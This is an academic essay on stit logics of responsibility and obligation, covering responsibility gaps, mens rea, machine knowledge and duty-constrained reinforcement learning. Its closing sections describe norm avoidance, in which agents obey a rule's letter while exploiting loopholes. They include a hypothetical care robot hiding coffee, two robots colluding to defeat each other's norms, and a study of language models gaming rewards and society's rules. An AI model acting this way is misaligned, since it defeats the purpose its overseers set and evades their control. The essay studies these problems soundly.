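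Intention is harder to model. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen represent each intention as a set of situations that the agent considers possible before she chooses, and she intends whatever is true throughout one of these sets. Suppose Ann knows that penicillin, the only cure for her patient, will also give him a rash. If she intends to give him penicillin, he gets a rash in every situation in that set, so she intends the rash too. Ramírez Abarca accepts that agents intend the consequences of what they intend, because his agents are ideally rational. But this removes much of the difference between acting knowingly and acting purposefully. The two still differ when an agent knowingly does something without intending even the act itself. His example is a driver who passes a stop sign because a terrorist in the car is threatening his family. It seems more natural to say that the driver intends to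 drive on and has an excuse.

Obligation determines whether responsibility brings blame or praise. Suppose penicillin is worth 10 if the patient is not allergic and 0 if he is, while the slower drug is worth 6 either way. He is allergic, but Ann puts the chance of this at only 10%.

- Objectively, she ought to give the slower drug, which is worth 6 rather than 0.
- Subjectively, she has no duty to give either drug, because neither is at least as good in both situations.
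- By her beliefs, she ought to give penicillin, which is worth 9 on average.

She has broken only the objective ought, and Ramírez Abarca assigns less blame for this than for breaking a subjective ought as well. She is also only causally responsible, the lowest degree of blame within any combination of duties. This seems right for a reasonable gamble that went wrong.

The thesis also revisits the modes of mens rea and adds a purposeful mode, in which the agent knows that the outcome is prohibited and sees to it knowingly and intentionally. For negligence, it introduces a second, "reasonable" agent who would have known that the act was harmful and prohibited, which is closer to the law than Broersen's treatment. The formula for recklessness still fails. It requires the agent to believe that, on some history, if she does the act, the harm follows. But this conditional is true on any history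 where she does not do the act, so she satisfies the formula merely by believing that she could have refrained. It would avoid this fault if it required her to believe that, on some history, she does the act and the harm follows.

All these definitions concern backward-looking responsibility, which is responsibility for what has already happened. dblp's *17th DEON 2025* (2025) lists a more recent paper by Broersen on the subject, "Reconsidering the Formalisation of Backward Looking Responsibility".

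### When a group acts and no member is responsible

Suppose Marie, Mel and Mo vote by secret ballot on a harmful proposal, which passes if at least two of them vote yes. All three do. As a group they see to it that the proposal passes. No member does so individually, because the other two could have voted it down. No member could have prevented it either, because the other two could have passed it anyway.

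Ramírez Abarca discusses a stranger case from Hein Duijf. Three people must decide whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires excellence in research, service and teaching. Each thinks the candidate fails on a different criterion, so all three oppose tenure. But each criterion gets two votes out of three, which is enough for tenure under the university's rules.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it occurs and she had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The responsibility gap is the set of combinations of actions that lead to a bad outcome for which nobody is counterfactually responsible. In the secret ballot, the gap contains all four combinations of votes that pass the proposal.

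Voting in turn makes the gap smaller, because later voters know the earlier votes. Suppose that Marie votes first, then Mel, then Mo:

| Marie | Mel | Mo | Who could have guaranteed rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | nobody |
| yes | yes | no | nobody |
| yes | no | yes | Mo |
| no | yes | yes | Mel and Mo |

The gap now contains only the two combinations in which Marie and Mel both vote yes. Jiang and Naumov close such gaps with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If Mel had voted no, either the proposal would have failed or Mo would have been responsible for passing it. Mel could therefore have avoided the gap, and so could Marie by voting no, which makes them both second-order responsible.

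Some cases require third-order responsibility. In one example, three factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant and decide in turn whether to dump it into a river, where 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If the first factory dumps, nobody can save the fish afterwards, and nobody is responsible at the first or second order. The first factory is third-order responsible because it could have avoided this situation by not dumping.

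Jiang and Naumov prove that order n is enough for n agents if each agent acts exactly once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier actions, and at least one combination of actions is acceptable. The proof takes an acceptable combination and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone before the last agent has followed it, the last agent can still prevent a bad outcome, and is responsible if one occurs. If everyone before the last two has followed it, the earlier of the two could have followed it too, ensuring that someone was responsible for any bad outcome, so she is second-order responsible if nobody is responsible at the first order. Each earlier agent adds at most one order.

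Checking whether a lower order would be enough is hard. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which roughly means that the question has 2d + 1 alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is a choice".

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov 2025) considers only first-order responsibility, for which choosing the order of decisions does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can do nothing, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency either. If the governor decides first, their positions are reversed. Yet if both refuse, each sees to it that the prisoner dies, in the stit sense. The definition of causal responsibility in Ramírez Abarca's thesis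 also requires the ability to prevent the outcome. This makes it more lenient, but it has the serious drawback that neither the board nor the governor is causally responsible for the death.

An order can also create diffusion, where more than one agent is responsible, as Mel and Mo are in the last row of the table. Jiang and Naumov regard this as a fault because each agent can blame the other. They prove that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete and checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. Checking that a procedure has neither is also Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

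Higher-order responsibility closes the gap in theory, but some of its results are hard to accept. If all three members vote yes in turn, Mo is not responsible at any order, simply because he voted last. The theorem also does not cover the secret ballot. There, no member has a vote that guarantees avoiding the gap, so the gap stays the same at every order.

One can instead relax the requirement that an agent could have *guaranteed* a better outcome. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that a group can be responsible when no member is. In later work they ask whether an agent took the action that was most effective in preventing the outcome. By that test, anyone who votes for the harmful proposal is responsible, since voting against it would have done more to stop it.

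In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility into shares. They add the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each agent's actual behaviour raises the probability of the bad outcome. They assume that agents not yet added do their best to prevent it. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Even if it had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.12. The first car's behaviour raises it from 0.12 to 0.6 if we add that car first, and from 0.2 to 1 if we add it second, so its share is the average increase, 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, which is the whole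 avoidable risk.

In the secret ballot, this method gives each member a third of the responsibility if all three vote yes. If only two do, each of them gets half and the dissenter gets nothing. These shares are more plausible than the results of higher-order responsibility. But they measure only causal responsibility, and Mu and Najib do not offer them as an account of moral responsibility.

### Can a machine know or intend anything?

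The main objection to these logics is that they take an agent's knowledge and intentions as given, when these are what most needs explaining. A model specifies which situations an agent cannot tell apart and what she intends, and the formulas then determine her responsibility. Ramírez Abarca counts computer programs and robots as possible agents if they have goals and mental states, but the formulas don't determine whether a given machine has them.

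*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) defines knowledge using a kind of model from computer science in which each agent has an internal state. An agent knows whatever is true in every situation where its internal state would be the same. Suppose a machine dispenses the penicillin instead of Ann. It knows about the patient's allergy if its memory contains a correct record of it, but not if its memory would be the same whether or not the patient was allergic.

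This definition is precise but too broad. Suppose the machine stores the patient's allergy to an ingredient and, separately, a list of the drug's ingredients that includes it. The definition implies that the machine knows the drug is dangerous for him, even if its program never compares the two records. The same difficulty arises outside stit. Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* uses causal models, but its definition of responsibility also has an epistemic condition, so we still have to decide what it means for a machine to be aware of the consequences of its action.

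The best reply to the objection is that a definition of guilt does not have to include a method for establishing the facts. Under the penal code, it matters whether a nurse knew about an allergy, even though the code doesn't explain how a jury should find out. Broersen's formulas are useful in the same way. An investigator has to show that the machine could not rule out a reaction if she wants to prove that it acted recklessly, and that it had ruled out every outcome *without* a reaction if she wants to prove that it acted knowingly.

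This reply is fairly convincing for knowledge, because engineers can examine what information a machine stores and how it uses that information. It is weaker for intention. Jurors have a rough idea of what would show that a nurse meant to harm her patient, but there is no comparable agreement about what would show intention in a machine. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The formulas would then apply to people again, and the question would be whether the manufacturer knew that the machine never compared its two records.

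## What has been built with these logics for artificial agents?

Computer scientists have used Horty's account of obligation in two ways. Some use proofs to check what follows from a set of duties, while others make a reward-seeking agent respect duties as it pursues a task.

### Checking duties by proof

In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded Horty's logic in the proof system Athena, so that a user could write a proof about an agent's duties and have the computer check every step. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, point out that there was still no proof search that was certain to finish, and that a failed search did not explain why a duty did not follow.

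Their own procedure takes a formula, the number of agents and, optionally, a maximum number of choices for each agent. It decides whether the formula is valid, meaning true in every model of Horty's logic. If it is, the procedure returns a proof. Otherwise it returns a counter-model, a finite model where the formula is false.

The search starts from the assumption that the formula is false at some outcome and derives what else must be true. If "Ann sees to it that the door is shut" must be false, for instance, the search adds an outcome of the same choice on which the door is open. If every line of search ends in a contradiction, the steps together form a proof, but if one line reaches a point where nothing more needs adding, its outcomes form the counter-model.

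Without a safeguard, the search may never end. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, "agent 1 is able to guarantee p, or agent 2 is able to guarantee q", each agent has at most two choices, and each new outcome requires the search to add another. The procedure therefore stops expanding an outcome when an earlier one on the same branch has the same formulas attached to it.

Each agent in these models has one or more ideal choices, and ought to see to whatever is true throughout them. The models contain no values, but the two logicians had shown earlier that one can convert Horty's models, which do contain them, into equivalent models of this kind.

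In their example, Yara has promised to return a borrowed hammer to Kai before noon, and she will arrive in time if she walks. To find out whether she has a duty to walk, the user enters these facts as premises and the duty as the conclusion. The procedure returns a counter-model in which her only ideal choice is to arrive before noon without walking, perhaps by bus, so she has no duty to walk. If walking is the only way to arrive before noon, the procedure returns a proof that she ought to walk.

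The procedure checks whether an action complies with Yara's duties by looking for a duty *not* to perform it. She may take the car, because no duty to avoid it follows from her promise. The test depends on the facts entered, so if roadworks would delay her past noon and nobody has entered that, taking the car still passes.

The procedure can also check whether an agent can fulfil all her duties together. Suppose Yara has also promised to collect a parcel for Lisa, and does not have time for both errands. The logic requires her to have at least one ideal choice, which fulfils all her duties, so the procedure returns a proof that the facts and duties contradict each other. This warning is useful, but it does not help her decide which promise to break. Since a contradiction implies every formula, a duty check on the same premises would find that she ought to do anything, for example, that she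 ought to keep the hammer.

Speed is another limitation. For stit without obligations, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard showed in 2008 that the decision problem is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with several, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Lyon and van Berkel accept that logical methods may not suit decisions an agent has to make quickly. They leave two tasks to future work: writing a prover that runs their procedure, and extending the procedure to time, knowledge and conditional duties.

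### From a decision process to a stit tree

An engineer who builds a robot usually has a particular model of its surroundings and wants to know what the robot ought to do there. The most common model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for entering each state. A policy picks one action for every state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

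Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rely on a translation from these processes into stit trees that Abbas had developed with Shea-Blymyer. It works as follows:

1. The starting state becomes the first moment of the tree.
2. Each action available there becomes a choice, which contains every history that the action may lead to.
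3. Each possible next state becomes a later moment, where the same steps apply. A state that the agent visits twice becomes two moments.
4. The action's name becomes the choice's action type.

The logic for these trees is expected act utilitarianism, which replaces dominance with expected value. A choice is optimal if no other choice has a higher expected value, and the agent ought to see to whatever is true under optimal action. In the gambling case, Ann's duty now depends on her chance of winning:

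| Chance of winning | Value of gambling | Value of refraining | Duty by expected value | Duty by dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 5 | refrain | none |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | gamble | none |

This answers the objection that the dominance ought requires too little. McNamara's driver ought to keep the appointment if the risk of a crash is small enough. The student whose university draws her examiner by lot again ought to study, because studying is worth 6 on average and slacking 3.5 if both examiners are equally likely.

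But the new ought may require too much. With a 0.51 chance of winning, gambling has an expected value of $5.10, so Ann violates a duty if she keeps her $5. The calculation also assumes that she will choose well later. Suppose that entering a casino is worth 8 if she leaves after one game and 0 if she stays all night, while going home is worth 5. By this calculation, she ought to enter even if she is sure to stay all night.

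Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the environment. Group duties and responsibility gaps therefore cannot arise in their models.

### Improving a policy under a duty

In Makarova and Abbas's system, a duty can require an outcome to have at least a given probability. For example, a robot ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.5, it reaches its goal and avoids a pit. The robot can fulfil this duty and still fall into the pit. They write such conditions in probabilistic computation tree logic, a standard language for describing systems that behave partly at random.

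Their algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying the duty:

1. Start from a policy that satisfies the duty.
2. For each state, calculate the probability that the agent will do what the duty requires, such as reaching the goal safely, if it follows the current policy from there.
3. Go through the states one at a time. In each, allow only the actions that keep this probability at or above the minimum. If success is already impossible from that state, allow every action.
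4. Find the allowed action with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if it improves on the current one.
5. Stop when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Many other methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent violates a norm. An agent that loses 3 points for trespassing will still trespass to gain 5. Makarova and Abbas's method is meant to rule out such trades by comparing rewards only among the actions that pass step 3.

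They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the duty and is a local optimum, meaning that no change of action in a single state would earn more reward without violating the duty. A better policy may exist, but reaching it may require changing several actions at once. They argue that each change preserves the duty and increases the reward, and that there are only finitely many policies.

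The claim that each change preserves the duty has a gap. The duty concerns the probability of success from the start, but step 3 checks the probability from whichever state is under review. Suppose a robot ought to reach its charger with probability at least 0.5. Half the time it slips into a ditch at the start and stays there. Otherwise it reaches a corridor, where a safe route always leads to the charger. The safe policy succeeds with probability 0.5, so it just meets the requirement. A shortcut from the corridor earns more reward but reaches the charger only half the time. Step 3 allows the shortcut because the probability of success from the corridor is 0.5, but the probability from the start falls to 0.25. Checking the probability from the start instead would close the gap.

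Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two toy problems small enough to find the best policy by trying every policy. In one, which had four states, the agent had to reach a particular state with probability at least 0.4. The starting policy had a value of 69.98. Two changes of action raised this to 71.05, the highest value possible under the duty, and raised the probability of reaching the target from 0.44 to 1.

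The other problem models a robot on a grid with six states. When the robot had to reach one of them with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71. To avoid this, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm sometimes pick an allowed action at random, even if this lowers the reward. In a harder version, the robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard first, with probability at least 0.85. In one run with random choices, the policy's value fell from 149.71 to 149.53 before rising to the best value, 168.42. Makarova and Abbas tried several rates of random choice, with 100 runs at each. Even at the most successful rate, 0.4, only 42 runs found the best policy.

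These tests show that the method can work on very small problems. It needs every transition probability in advance, so the agent plans in a world it already knows instead of learning from experience. The agent must also always know which state it is in, unlike Ann when the coin is hidden. Makarova and Abbas leave processes with hidden states to future work.

### Do the values or the duties come first?

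Horty derives duties from values. If a robot's only values are the rewards for its task, it ought to do whatever best accomplishes the task, and it can have no duty to do otherwise. Makarova and Abbas therefore distinguish the explicit reward for the task from an implicit reward that underlies the robot's duties.

One example is a home care robot that earns its explicit reward by finishing its chores quickly. Its implicit reward would have to reflect social expectations, for example that breakfast follows the shower on most days and that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. The robot should then choose the quickest of the policies that score highest on the implicit reward.

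However, the algorithm never uses an implicit reward. It takes the duty directly as a formula, and the proof of the guarantee does not use stit. Makarova and Abbas explain that a suitable implicit reward may not exist. Other researchers have proved that rewards for individual steps cannot capture certain requirements in another temporal logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of their logic.

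In that case, one would have to assign values to whole histories, which would require a criterion for which histories deserve a high value. The obvious criterion is the formula that states the duty, but then the duty would determine the values from which Horty derives it. Makarova and Abbas concede that this circularity seems to make the values unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of obligation in stit.

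The problem arises even for a simple duty. Suppose three routes lead to a goal with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and a robot ought to reach it with probability at least 0.5. If histories that reach the goal are worth more than those that do not, only the 0.9 route is optimal, so the robot ought to take it. If they are worth the same, all three routes are optimal, including the one that the duty forbids. To permit only the 0.5 and 0.9 routes, one would have to give the histories on the 0.4 route a lower value *because* the duty forbids it.

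This circularity damages Horty's explanation of duties more than it damages his logic. Lyon and van Berkel's models have ideal choices but no values, and they support the same reasoning about the dominance ought. An engineer who already knows the rules can start from them. But a robot that has only rules has no guidance in situations the rules do not cover, where values can yield duties that nobody has written down.

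### Obeying only the letter of a norm

Two other papers at DEON 2025 also concern norms in reinforcement learning but address different problems. The title dblp lists for Matthias Scheutz and Daniel Little's paper, "Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning", indicates that they aim to make learning fast by keeping the norms simple. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) ask whether conforming to a norm is enough. They define norm avoidance as following a norm's formal rules while exploiting loopholes to get around its purpose. They compare several remedies on benchmark examples and identify the limits of each.

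Suppose the home care robot must never hurry someone who is drinking coffee. If the robot could hide the coffee, Makarova and Abbas's algorithm would favour doing so, because the robot would then never violate the norm and would finish its chores sooner. The designer could add a norm against hiding coffee, but would have to foresee every such workaround. Simple norms are probably easier to enforce during learning, but they may also leave more loopholes.

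Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), reviews earlier systems that both extract norms and make agents follow them. Some learn norms from observed behaviour, while others add penalties or ethical rewards. None of the papers on these systems explicitly discusses agents that exploit the reward itself. Alcaraz offers a way to reduce norm avoidance, but reports that no existing method is guaranteed to eliminate it.

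His approach covers only cases where the agent itself is responsible for defeating the norm, so it depends on how responsibility is defined. He notes that other definitions may be more relevant to the law. Two agents could also cooperate, each defeating the norm that restricts the other. For example, one care robot could hide the coffee so that a second robot is allowed to hurry the patient, and the second could defeat a norm that restricts the first in return.

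### Agents based on language models

None of these systems controls an agent based on a language model. Three works from 2026 address closely related subjects, but they do not apply stit to such agents.

Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a problem much like norm avoidance in language models. Reinforcement learning often leads these models to exploit gaps in their reward functions. Laws and regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but often leave their purpose partly unstated. The researchers built 72 simulated social environments to test whether the same training leads models to find loopholes in society's rules, which they call societal hacking. The study is experimental and does not start from a logic of obligation.

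In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) apply deontic logic to legal contracts. They add obligations to the situation calculus, a formal language for describing how actions change the world. In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to lock it again, which lasts until something explicitly ends it. The extended calculus would let a computer track how each step of a contract changes what the parties owe each other.

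*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* proposes combining the two technologies. In Alcaraz's system, representatives of the people affected by a robot's behaviour argue about whether a norm applies. He suggests that language models could conduct these arguments, with a formal transcript that would let others verify the reasoning. The models could raise considerations that the designers had not thought of. But a formal check would cover only the transcript, so it would miss facts that a model had misstated or left out, such as the roadworks on Yara's route.
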